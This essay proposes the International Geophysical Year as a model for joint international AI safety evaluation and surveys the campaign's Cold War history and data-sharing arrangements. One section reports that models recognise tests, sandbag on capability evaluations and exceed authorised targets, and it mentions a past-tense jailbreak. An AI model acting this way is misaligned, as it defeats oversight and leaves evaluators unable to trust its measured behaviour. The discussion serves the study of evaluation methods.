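# The International Geophysical Year as a model for international AI safety research

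## What a research campaign is and why AI risk is hard to measure

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a scientific programme in which researchers from 67 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, measured the Earth by common standards and pooled the results. It ran for eighteen months during the Cold War, from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. The United States and China are now rivals in artificial intelligence, and neither can reliably measure how dangerous the most capable AI systems are. Could they and other states run a similar fixed-term programme to measure those dangers together?

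The answer depends partly on politics and secrecy, and partly on the more basic question of whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough for the pooled numbers to be meaningful.

### The campaign as a form

The IGY was a research campaign, meaning a programme with fixed start and end dates in which many parties measure the same things by agreed methods, each country pays for its own part, and all the data go into a common pool. Because the campaign has an end date, a government that joins founds no permanent body and takes on no open-ended cost, and its scientists can stop on schedule without anyone having to withdraw.

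A standing institution has no such closing date. One example is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Unlike a campaign, an expert assessment reviews existing studies and makes no new measurements. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the work of a large international group of experts, is one example. A treaty binds states to do something or to refrain from it, whereas participants in a campaign promise only to measure and to share, and remain free to build what they like.

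International research campaigns are older than the Cold War. In 1875 Karl Weyprecht, an Austro-Hungarian naval officer, proposed that countries coordinate their observations in the Arctic instead of sending separate expeditions. He died before the first International Polar Year began in 1882. Georg Neumayer, who directed the German Maritime Observatory, organised it, and eleven countries took part, including Russia and the United States. They ran twelve stations in the Arctic and two in the sub-Antarctic, and recorded the weather, the Earth's magnetism, the aurora, tides and the movement of ice. They did this in the same year so that several stations could observe the same event. A magnetic disturbance recorded at one station might be a local oddity or the result of a faulty instrument. If stations far apart recorded it at the same time, researchers could rule out those explanations and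 begin to work out how far it reached.

Forty-four countries joined the second Polar Year, in 1932–33, with 27 Arctic stations. The Great Depression ended the plan for a network in Antarctica. The organisers created a world data centre, but the programme lost much of its stations' data in the Second World War. Participants in a campaign among potential enemies therefore need to keep copies of their shared archive in more than one place, so that the data survive if one site is destroyed.

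### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to perform tasks such as writing text or software. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and the label passes quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the model's successor, from 17 November. (A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.)

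An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a simple example. The tester gives the model a difficult or impossible task with an authorised target, and records how often the model goes beyond that target to complete the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

Readers of OpenAI's announcement cannot tell whether the two models ran under the same conditions to produce this result. OpenAI said that Sol ran without the public version's safeguards, but did not say whether the other model did too. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

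### Why two testers get different numbers

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a hacking test on a single try. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10%. A second tester allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on a single try, so the second tester will report about 65%. Both results are correct, but someone who compares them without knowing the number of attempts could conclude that the testers measured different models.

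The number of attempts is only one of the settings a tester has to choose. Another is the wording of the prompt, the text given to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that performance depends heavily on this wording, and that adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems can significantly reduce accuracy. Testers also choose which tools to provide, and a model that can run code or search the web may complete tasks it would otherwise fail. They can often adjust how much the model reasons before it answers, too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the safety and capability scores describe the model under different settings, and another institute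 could defend the opposite choice in either case.

Scoring also makes risk hard to measure. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have answered. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 30. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures, 86% if they are left out, and 90% if they count as successes. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary, quotes a passage from the model's system card according to which OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biological tests, to get a cautious upper bound. The commentary suggests that the few large gains in those tests probably came from this scoring rule rather than from greater ability.

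A single model name can also cover several variants that behave differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of variants that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, asked them for help with evading screening. An early variant, with an outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. All of this happened between 26 October and 13 November. Two institutes that tested "GPT-6.2 Astra" two weeks apart could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether it would help, and each could have been right about the variant it received.

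Differences in performance across languages and cultures are properties of the models themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, and another, covering 83 languages, in which models performed substantially worse in non-Latin scripts. Like the differences between one polar station and another, these gaps are what an international campaign would set out to find. But nobody can see them clearly while testers in different countries also use different prompts, numbers of attempts and scoring methods.

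Test questions, or discussions of them, can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and Bengio and colleagues write that most developers neither track nor disclose it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Worried about contamination, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination cannot explain all of its lead.

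The fresh test has its own weakness because it is small. If a model succeeded on ten of 20 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 30% to about 70%. Unpublished material is hard to get in large amounts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of collecting 21 private results from seven academics for a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The problem would be worse for a joint campaign than for a single company, because every institute needs the same items and each additional holder is another route by which they can leak. Geophysicists did not have this problem, because publishing one magnetic reading did not make the next one less reliable.

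Testers can fix some of these problems by agreeing on their settings and writing them down. Ten governments and blocs have begun to do so in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members also run joint tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises where they stood after a meeting in San Diego in 2025. They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, report how they drew out the model's abilities, and give estimates of uncertainty. They had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be, how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, or what information to share and what to hold back. Since the Network's members are mostly allies, their lack of agreement on what to share suggests that rivals would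 find it hard to agree on this.

### Models that recognise tests

Another difficulty, which geophysicists did not face, is that a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the newest model from the American developer Anthropic, often recognised that it was being tested. It told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

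The problem has grown since. According to the safety overview in the GPT-6.2 card of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, a finding that Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The trade outlet Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions will recognise every test. That is a long extrapolation from two models, but there is little doubt about the direction.

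The effect on a score depends on the test. In a test of behaviour, such as the one with the authorised target, a model that detects it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a result of 0% hard to interpret. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model may score lower than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A low score on a weapons test can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is sandbagging. Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, and averaging over more institutes would not remove them, since every institute would be testing the same model. Standardisation might make the errors worse, because a model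 can learn to recognise a test that everyone runs in the same form.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Their evidence is from before December 2025 and so predates the GPT-6 models, but little in the 2026 system cards suggests that the gap has closed.

Some of the gap comes from tests that don't measure what they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can often find the right option by a shortcut and score well without the skill being tested. A benchmark (a fixed set of items for comparing models) also stops separating models once most of them score near the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

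A sound test may still predict little about ordinary use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also cannot think of everything in advance. Other researchers got past a model's safety training merely by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

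Common methods make results comparable, but they do not solve these problems. If every participant in a campaign ran the same poor test with the same settings, their results would match, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction. For dangerous abilities, the finding people usually hope for, that the model *cannot* do something, is the hardest to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

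Access is a separate problem. Researchers at the stations of 1882 could observe the aurora without anyone's permission, but frontier models belong to companies. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. A campaign that tested only released models would therefore miss the most capable systems, and only the companies would know how large the gap was.

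## How the International Geophysical Year brought Cold War rivals into one programme

On 5 April 1950 the physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail gave a dinner at their house in Silver Spring, Maryland. Their main guest was Sydney Chapman, a British geophysicist on his way to a conference at the California Institute of Technology. Another guest, Lloyd Berkner, was an American radio engineer and an expert on the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves. According to Zwart's short history for the American Geophysical Union, Berkner asked Chapman whether it was about time for another International Polar Year. The first two had been fifty years apart, so the third was not due until 1982.

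As Korsmo (2007) recounts in *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year*, Chapman observed that 1957–58 would be a time of maximum solar activity, and that settled the date. Solar activity peaks about every eleven years, and the magnetic storms and auroras that disturb radio signals are more common near the peak. The second Polar Year had fallen in a quiet period. Choosing the solar maximum also had a political advantage, because nobody could suspect a government of picking the date to suit itself. AI has no such natural date, so the organisers of a campaign would have to defend whichever months they chose.

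### From the unions to an organising committee

The plan's supporters took it to other scientists before governments. They presented it in May to about twenty geophysicists in California, in July to a larger conference at Pennsylvania State University, and in September to the Mixed Commission on the Ionosphere in Brussels. The commission drew its members from three international unions, for radio science, astronomy, and geodesy and geophysics. The bureau of the unions' parent body, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), endorsed the plan in January 1951, and in October ICSU's executive board decided to create a special committee, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the programme. The committee, usually called CSAGI after its French initials, first met in October 1952. Chapman became its president, Berkner its vice-president and the Belgian Marcel Nicolet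 its secretary-general.

By then the plan had expanded beyond the polar regions. In August 1951 the Danish meteorologist Johannes Egedal argued at a meeting in Brussels that observers should take readings all over the Earth, especially at the equator. The World Meteorological Organization, an intergovernmental body, backed him, and Egedal later suggested the name International Geophysical Year to Chapman. Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, reconstructs this history from archives in several countries and quotes Egedal's worry about the possible "non-cooperation of certain great nations". If the Soviet Union stayed out, a worldwide programme would have an enormous gap in its coverage.

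In November 1952 CSAGI invited the national scientific bodies that belonged to ICSU. It was disappointed that only 23 countries responded, so in 1954 it asked every country, including those outside ICSU, to form a committee, as Lyubovtseva, Gvishiani and colleagues (2020) report in *Sixtieth anniversary of the International Geophysical Year (1957–2017)*. By November 1957 the number of participating countries had reached 67.

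### Why the Soviet reply took eighteen months

The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not belong to ICSU. A few Soviet astronomers were members of the International Astronomical Union, but Western scientists had hardly any senior colleagues in Moscow they could write to. Relations within the union were also strained. It had agreed to hold its 1951 assembly in Leningrad, but cancelled after China entered the Korean War, despite vigorous Soviet objections.

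Soviet scientists also had reason to be careful at home. In 1949 Stalin presided over a Politburo meeting on the "unsatisfactory" state of Soviet geology, where officials feared that information about uranium reserves was leaking abroad. In the purge that followed, several leading geologists lost their posts, and at least four died under interrogation or later in the gulag. Vladimir Belousov, the seismologist who later represented the Soviet IGY abroad, was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities on a par with Soviet ones.

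Korsmo writes that Moscow was invited in 1953 and took eighteen months to accept. Bulkeley found an earlier invitation in the files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, dated 8 September 1952, and the first sign of acceptance in a letter of 4 March 1954, also eighteen months later. Western scientists repeated the invitation four times in between. Within the Academy, the department of geophysics and geography answered favourably in January 1953, but the department of physics and mathematics had still not answered in June, when the Academy's chief scientific secretary sent it a reminder.

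Stalin had died in March, between those two dates. Bulkeley and Lyubovtseva et al. both treat his death as the turning point. The timing fits, although the Academy's records are sparse and Bulkeley infers the officials' caution largely from their delay. The wider change in Soviet policy is stronger evidence. In the spring of 1954 the Soviet Union was also about to join UNESCO, and the Academy had decided to enter the international geophysical union after 25 years outside it. Chapman and his colleagues could not have caused that change, but because they kept writing, the Academy had an invitation to accept when the policy changed.

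The Soviet Union sent a delegation to the geophysical union's assembly in Rome in September 1954, but had not settled who would attend CSAGI's meeting there a few days later. While officials decided, Belousov and several colleagues visited volcanological and seismological institutes in southern Italy. They returned for the closing session and announced that the Academy hoped to take part in every aspect of the IGY.

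A year later, in Brussels, the Soviet delegation presented a programme as comprehensive as the American one and more ambitious in some fields. The Soviets offered 15 of the 48 ships planned for oceanography and three new permanent seismic stations in the Arctic. The delegates kept silent only on rockets and satellites. Korsmo writes that the Soviet plans for sea ice, permafrost and Arctic rivers prompted the Americans to enlarge their own data collection at both poles.

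### Committees by subject, money by country

CSAGI's members officially represented scientific unions, not countries. For each subject, an international committee built a worldwide plan from the projects that national committees proposed. The international committee could point out gaps in geographic coverage, but a national committee had to volunteer to fill them.

Soviet scientists at first disliked the rule that CSAGI's members represented scientific unions rather than countries. At a private meeting in a Rome hotel room, they asked how large countries such as India, China and the Soviet Union would be represented. CSAGI's officers explained the rule, then assured them that an accommodation would be easy. In 1955 Ivan Bardin, the metallurgist who headed the Soviet committee, simply told Nicolet who the two Soviet "representatives" would be. National representation was thus introduced informally,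 and the rule survived because CSAGI was willing to overlook the exception.

The US National Academy of Sciences appointed a national committee of sixteen in March 1953. Its working groups and thirteen technical panels drew in nearly 200 more scientists, according to the National Academies' *The International Geophysical Year*. The committee and the National Science Foundation organised the American research effort, which received more than 1,100 grants worth over $43 million, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year*.

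The Soviet Union ran its part of the IGY through the state. In June 1956 the Council of Ministers ordered government bodies to carry out the Soviet committee's plans, and twenty ministries and departments took part. The Soviet programme still nearly failed. Institute directors diverted IGY money to other purposes, a standard practice in Soviet management, and about fifty stations were not ready on time. The original budget was 13 million roubles, but spending looked likely to reach about 25 million by 1958.

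The Soviet committee wanted at least another year because it had lost so much data to late starts. The American committee had promised Congress that the programme would end in 1958 and that it would ask for no more money. The two sides agreed to continue through 1959, which the Americans called "International Geophysical Cooperation" and the Soviets still called the IGY. A fixed end date limits spending, as the promise to Congress shows, but a participant that starts late may have little to contribute by then.

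CSAGI drew up common methods of observation and a calendar of Regular World Days, when stations everywhere would observe more intensively. Solar disturbances could not be scheduled, so a warning system alerted stations to them. Its main centre was at Fort Belvoir, outside Washington, and the busiest of the others was at a geophysical institute near Moscow.

This system went into action a week before the official opening. On 24 June 1957 Soviet observers detected the first signs of a major solar flare, and their institute suggested that Fort Belvoir call an Alert, the second-highest level of activity. The Americans did so the next day. After another flare on 28 June they called a Special World Interval, the highest level, which stations could sustain for only four days. Because scientists in the two countries had agreed in advance on what counted as an emergency and who would declare it, they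 could act on each other's observations within a day.

### How large it was

Counts of the people involved differ by a factor of ten. The Eisenhower Library's *International Geophysical Year (IGY)* gives nearly 30,000 scientists, Doel's *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (2024) gives some 60,000, and Zwart gives nearly 80,000 scientists and volunteers. Lyubovtseva and colleagues give about 300,000 specialists, which presumably includes technicians and support staff. Most writers put the number of countries at 67, but the Eisenhower Library gives more than 70.

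Bulkeley explains some of the disagreement over the number of stations. He uses the list in the IGY's official *Annals*, which has 2,456 sites: 558 American, 223 Soviet, 129 British and the rest spread over some sixty other committees. Those three countries ran 37% of the sites. Soviet sources often give 500 Soviet stations because they count the instruments for each subject at a single site as a separate station. The number of subjects also depends on how they are counted. NASA's *70 Years Ago* lists eleven sciences, plus rockets and satellites as one additional field of work and the World Days as another, while the American committee had separate panels for satellites and rockets.

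Some of the work was dangerous. Bulkeley counts 100 people who died in accidents or from sudden illness during the five years of preparation and observation, including twelve Soviet citizens.

### Military reasons for peaceful measurements

Governments paid for all this partly because their armed forces wanted to know the same things as the scientists. Doel explains that long-range bombers, submarines and guided missiles had to pass through an environment that nobody understood well enough to operate them accurately. Magnetic storms and auroras interfered with military radio. The US Navy expected decisive fighting in northern seas and needed to know how to operate in ice.

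After the war, the US Research and Development Board coordinated research for the armed services through panels of officers and civilian scientists, with Berkner as its executive secretary. According to Korsmo, a panel or working group of the board had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years earlier, and many of the people involved later sat on IGY committees. Late in 1950, for example, a panel on radio propagation recommended a north–south chain of stations near 75° west to study the ionosphere. Two years later, the international plans had added two more chains, one through Europe and one through the Far East.

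Berkner also advised the State Department on top-secret psychological warfare. In 1950 he attached a "Secret Supplement" to a study of science in the department. The supplement described how scientific attachés at embassies could help gather intelligence. He saw international meetings as a way to find out what Eastern bloc scientists knew. More than one of his IGY colleagues later admitted that they had no idea what he was doing.

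The US government was equally frank in private about the satellite it planned to launch during the IGY. A policy paper of May 1955, which accompanies the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), recommended a launch under international auspices "in order to emphasize its peaceful purposes". It required that the United States keep its freedom of action and protect its classified information, and that the launch not delay major defence programmes. The paper also listed benefits for missile research and military communications. Korsmo writes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, similarly approved a satellite only after assurances that it would not divert attention or resources from the missile that was to carry it.

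The Soviet Union had its own reasons to join. Russia had played a central part in the first Polar Year, and in 1954 the Soviet Academy of Sciences was campaigning for more autonomy and more contact with foreigners. A worldwide programme gave it grounds to ask for both, as well as for new stations and instruments. The government was concerned about its prestige, and since 1950 it had claimed a right to take part in any talks on Antarctica's future.

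The National Academies describe CSAGI as "non-nationalistic, apolitical", but Goossen (2020) argues in *A benchmark for the environment* that security concerns led American strategists to seek worldwide help in studying the Earth, and that leading scientists presented the work as non-political despite its direct military uses. Other historians disagree about how to judge the result. In Doel's survey of the literature, one calls the IGY "arms control by other means" and another says it had a "Jekyll and Hyde personality". Doel reports that recent scholars have generally stressed the cooperation.

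The military panels help explain why money and expertise were available for the IGY. They are weaker evidence that the armed services designed it. The field was small, so many of the same experts would have served on both the military panels and the IGY committees anyway, and the push to cover the whole planet came from a Danish meteorologist and the World Meteorological Organization. Military interest also gave each side a reason to cooperate, because American and Soviet forces each wanted readings from places their own people could not go.

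This need for access to the other side's territory may be harder to reproduce in AI. American scientists could not measure the ionosphere over Siberia from the United States, but an American laboratory can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. The unreleased systems inside companies would be a closer equivalent to Soviet territory.

### An attempt to keep the Soviets out of Antarctica

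At Rome in 1954 CSAGI called for as many nations as possible to set up stations in Antarctica, but the American government tried to get round this open invitation. It was "strongly opposed" when the Soviet delegates said they hoped to send an expedition, and Berkner, who was in charge of CSAGI's Antarctic planning, tried to have the station sites allocated before they could formally announce one. A CSAGI meeting would have required notice to every national committee, including the Soviet one, so in February 1955 he asked Nicolet to have Georges Laclavère, the French general secretary of the geophysical union, call a separate meeting in Paris and invite only the committees that had already announced Antarctic plans.

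Laclavère was at his tea plantation in India, and the full proposal did not reach him until April. By then the Soviet Academy belonged to his union, and he had to think about his future dealings with it. On 10 June he sent Belousov all the papers for the meeting. The Academy announced an expedition on 29 June, and Belousov reached Paris on 8 July, the third day of the meeting. The Americans had already promised stations at the South Pole and on the stretch of coast the Soviets wanted. Belousov argued for both sites, then accepted others in the interior, near the geomagnetic pole and at the point farthest from the sea.

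Bulkeley concludes that the Western policy of exclusion was not feasible after that. CSAGI's rules had not stopped its vice-president from working for his government, but they had forced him to go outside the committee, where he depended on a man whose union had just gained a Soviet member.

### How mainland China dropped out

The Communists had won China's civil war in 1949, and the Nationalist government had fled to Taiwan, where its academy still belonged to ICSU. *China and the International Geophysical Year* (Wang and Zhang, 2010) draws on Chinese sources to show how Beijing responded to the programme. The Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing was invited in December 1952, but its leaders decided that their answer would depend on Moscow's. The academy at first agreed to take part, after Bardin wrote in March 1955 that the Soviet Union had joined and Belousov toured China to argue for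 joining.

When Zhu Kezhen, the Harvard-trained meteorologist who chaired the Chinese committee, accepted in September, he warned that China would find it difficult to participate if the IGY included Taiwan. CSAGI replied that it welcomed all scientists, and then that Taiwan had formed no committee. These replies let both sides postpone the question. China raised the number of its meteorological stations in the programme from five to ninety and built new stations in Lhasa to record magnetism and earthquakes. According to Zhu, the foreign currency for their instruments was more than double what the Nationalists had spent on all scientific research in a year.

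In late 1956 the US State Department, alarmed that Chinese scientists had attended a CSAGI meeting in Barcelona, prompted Taiwan to apply to join. The academy in Taipei also demanded that CSAGI strike the People's Republic from its list. Chapman refused, but felt he could not turn the academy away because it belonged to ICSU. Beijing answered in February 1957 that it would withdraw if CSAGI admitted Taiwan.

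In April Zhu tried to soften this, writing that China would not object to scientists from Taiwan at IGY gatherings so long as they acknowledged the People's Republic, even implicitly, as China's sole representative. In June CSAGI offered to drop the word "national" throughout its list of participants and to enter two Chinese committees, "Peking" and "Taipei", one after the other. CSAGI had avoided recognising governments by dealing with scientific bodies. This had worked for the Soviet Union, which had only one academy, but for China the choice of academy was itself the dispute. An AI campaign that wanted Beijing to join would do well to settle how it listed Taiwanese participants before sending invitations.

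On 26 June the leaders of the Chinese committee agreed to protest without withdrawing. If no solution was found, they would keep taking measurements at home, send no data abroad and obtain foreign data through the Soviet Union. The Foreign Ministry overruled them the next day, and on 29 June, two days before the IGY began, China pulled out. The Wilson Center has published a translation of a reply from Beijing to a Soviet colleague's telegram, in which the withdrawal is blamed on an American scheme to create two Chinas.

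Doel describes the American role in this as covert political intervention, based on archival evidence of the State Department's contacts with Taiwan's embassy. Wang and Zhang go further and argue that Washington almost certainly knew its move would drive China out. That is an inference about intent, but it has some support, since Beijing had stated its position on Taiwan in 1955. Beijing still had a choice, as the committee's plan to stay shows.

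China kept making observations, and some of its data reached the archive in Moscow. But without a deadline to meet for foreign partners, work on compiling the data slackened. By May 1958 the Chinese were producing monthly reports as planned only for sunspots and for the ionosphere on World Days. Their meteorological reports had stopped after September 1957, and there were none for geomagnetism or seismology. Wang and Zhang concede that staying in the programme might not have produced the missing reports, but think that international obligations would have helped.

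The same dispute arose at CSAGI's last assembly, in the summer of 1958. The Eisenhower administration refused to recognise four of the countries with IGY committees, so the American committee could not host the assembly and the delegates met in Moscow. This time the delegation from Taiwan apparently received no visas. The State Department urged the American scientists to walk out, but the assembly went ahead.

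## What the Geophysical Year shared and what it withheld

The Moscow assembly also failed to settle a dispute over which recordings of each other's satellites the United States and the Soviet Union had to hand over. By that summer the IGY had working rules for nearly every other subject. Observers sent their readings to shared archives, and scientists from any country could ask for copies.

### Open archives in two rival countries

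The Soviet side helped secure this openness. Bulkeley credits Belousov, who spoke up at the Brussels assembly in 1955, with ensuring that all scientists would have access to IGY data. He probably did so because the Soviet Academy did not yet belong to ICSU, and a rule that favoured members could have denied it access.

*The Origins and Principles of the World Data Center System* (Korsmo, 2010) reports that the organisers wanted full and open access for researchers but also meant to respect each investigator's right to publish his own results. These aims can conflict, because a scientist who shares his readings promptly may see someone else publish them first. Korsmo's earlier history describes an ideal of access in which archive staff could not turn away a researcher who managed to enter the host country and reach the archive. This ideal did not guarantee entry to the country, as the delegation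 from Taiwan found in 1958.

CSAGI invited national academies to set up the archives, called World Data Centers, at their own expense and to keep the data indefinitely. The American and Soviet academies each offered to cover every subject, and their archives became Center A and Center B. Academies elsewhere took on single subjects, and CSAGI called their archives Center C. As the World Data Center for Geomagnetism, Kyoto, explains, some subjects had one Center C in Western Europe and another in Asia or Australasia. The ionosphere and geomagnetism therefore each had four matching archives, while oceanography had only the American and Soviet ones.

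Each of the three centers was split among multiple sites. The American center had several repositories around the country, and the Soviet center had two institutes. One institute handled eight subjects, and the other, a geophysical institute near Moscow that also ran the region's solar warnings, handled the remaining five.

CSAGI wanted duplicates partly for convenience and partly to guard against losses like those of the second Polar Year. *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)* (James, 2025) adds that the war had also cut scientists off from records that survived, because often the only set was on the Allied or the Axis side. Keeping a copy in each camp guarded against this too. Once the Soviet readings were in Washington and the American ones in Moscow, neither government could take back what it had given.

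The national committees had to deliver accurate data to the centers on time, and the centers stored, catalogued and copied it. Archibald Day, a British coordinator in Brussels, tracked the data from the stations to the centers and checked that each center copied its holdings for the others.

CSAGI drew up a data plan for each subject, specifying what the committees should send, and published the plans as Guides to Data Exchange. The International Council for Science's *World Data Center System* dates the series from 1957. A later edition, the *Third consolidated guide to international data exchange through the World Data Centres*, sets out what committees, institutions and individual scientists should forward and what the centers should do with the data.

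The first edition of the Guide came very late. In February 1957 a regional conference for the western Pacific urged CSAGI to speed up its work on the criteria for exchanging ionospheric data. In April thirty delegates met at Uccle, outside Brussels, and were still discussing the centers' responsibilities. According to a bulletin of the international radio science union, URSI (1957), Day planned to issue the Guide on about 7 June, less than four weeks before the IGY began. Center B was still not working at the end of that year. Data arrived slowly at first, and the flow did not show that the system worked until the end of 1959. The international council then kept the centers going, and they later became part of today's World Data System.

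CSAGI could not punish a committee that failed to deliver data, and deliveries were uneven. A survey for the American committee in May 1959 found the flow of Soviet data "considerable" and, in several subjects, above the world average. It was weak for auroras and glaciers and unsatisfactory for rockets and satellites. The Soviets complained too, because committees could choose whether to send data to Moscow as well as to a Western center, and few outside the Eastern bloc did. In many categories, Center B's holdings for 1957–59 came from fewer than half of the committees. Copying between centers should have closed such gaps, but evidently did not close all of them.

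### Basic data and finished products

The historian Elena Aronova has used Soviet and American archives to study why two governments that expected to fight each other allowed this. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science has published a summary of her account. By her count, all thirteen IGY subjects had direct military uses. After 1945, the secrecy around nuclear weapons had spread to geophysics. The armed forces wanted the other side's readings, and scientists saw a chance to move the line between open and classified data.

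The planners drew a new distinction between "basic data" and "final products". Basic data were the smallest units of information, such as a single reading of pressure or magnetic field strength. The planners argued that such a reading had no value without its context, so a country could safely give it to an enemy. Final products, such as reports, combined and interpreted readings, and a government could classify them. The Guides listed what counted as open under this distinction.

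Aronova calls the underlying idea of knowledge thin and "atomistic", with good reason. The IGY existed because readings from many places are more informative together than separately, and a rival with a complete set could supply the missing context. Olsakova, another historian of the Soviet part in the programme, points out that experts could use geophysical observations to estimate the size of the other side's nuclear tests. Pressure records from a dozen stations, with the times at which the wave passed each of them, would reveal a good deal more about an explosion than a single record.

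The distinction between measurements and analysis was therefore a poor guide to what was harmless, but it worked better as a rule for officials. An official could tell a table of hourly readings from an analytical report without predicting what an opponent might do with the table. Each side's military also gained the other's measurements while keeping its own analysis, which made the risk easier to accept. It is less obvious whether such a line could be drawn for AI tests, since a single answer from a model can be dangerous by itself.

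Even with agreement on what was open, Aronova finds that the exchange of data needed constant negotiation and oversight, though geophysicists spoke of "torrents of data" flowing in and out of the centers. Staff on both sides counted the "pieces of data" they sent and received. Those who ran the Soviet center regularly told their superiors that the Soviet Union was getting more than it gave. In her account, this imbalance kept the exchange going.

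In a pool with many members, two countries can both gain even if the exchange between them is unequal, because each also receives data from the others. The Soviet Union ran about 9% of the IGY's fixed sites, and the United States ran 23%. If every site had produced the same amount of data and every committee had delivered all of it, the Soviet Union would have received about ten items for each one it contributed, and the United States more than three. Both could have reported a net gain to their governments, although in a straight exchange between the two, the Americans would have given more than twice as much as they got. The real figures were certainly messier, since so many committees sent nothing to Moscow. Still, the smaller countries' participation made the exchange between the large ones easier to defend.

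Aronova concludes that data became a currency, held mainly by the United States and the Soviet Union. Formal agreements set out what each side should exchange, but the value of an item depended on Cold War politics. Counting the items received was useful because it would reveal when a committee stopped sending data. But it also rewarded bulk, since the count didn't measure whether anyone could use the data.

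In *Doing Things with Data*, a description of the same project, she likens the archives to "gigantic copy centers". They accumulated hundreds of miles of microfilm, yet scientists at the time used only a minority of the IGY's data, and many of the records are still "buried". Most were analogue: curves on paper, photographs, maps and columns of figures. Anyone who wanted to compare records of a magnetic storm from fifty stations might first have to measure fifty curves by hand.

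In 1955, according to the UK Solar System Data Centre, CSAGI recommended that the centers prepare for data in machine-readable form, which then meant punched cards and punched tape. But computers came late to the centers. In the 1960s the Americans mostly tried to convert the old records for computers. Soviet geophysicists were as interested in microfilm machines as in computers. These machines could search and sort images without converting them, and they were easier to get, partly because computers were closely tied to the military. East Germany made several models that the Soviets could adapt. By the end of the decade the centers held the largest collection of environmental data in the history of geophysics, but extracting anything from it was still extremely hard.

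Technology only partly explains the unused records. Bulkeley points out that, strictly speaking, the IGY consisted of collecting and exchanging measurements. Scientists were left to turn them into new knowledge in their own institutions, so no international committee had the duty or the money to make sure the measurements were analysed. Many people did analyse them, and the IGY's bibliography has some 6,400 entries, more than 1,000 of them by Soviet authors. The unused records do not make the collection a failure, but they are a reason to plan and pay for analysis from the start.

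### Soviet rockets and satellites

When Soviet delegates said nothing about rockets and satellites at Brussels in 1955, the Americans suspected they were hiding something. One of the Americans, the Air Force physicist Peter Wyckoff, described a Soviet observer named Pinus who seemed to speak no English in the working group. When Wyckoff met him at an embassy reception, Pinus replied in perfect English and walked away.

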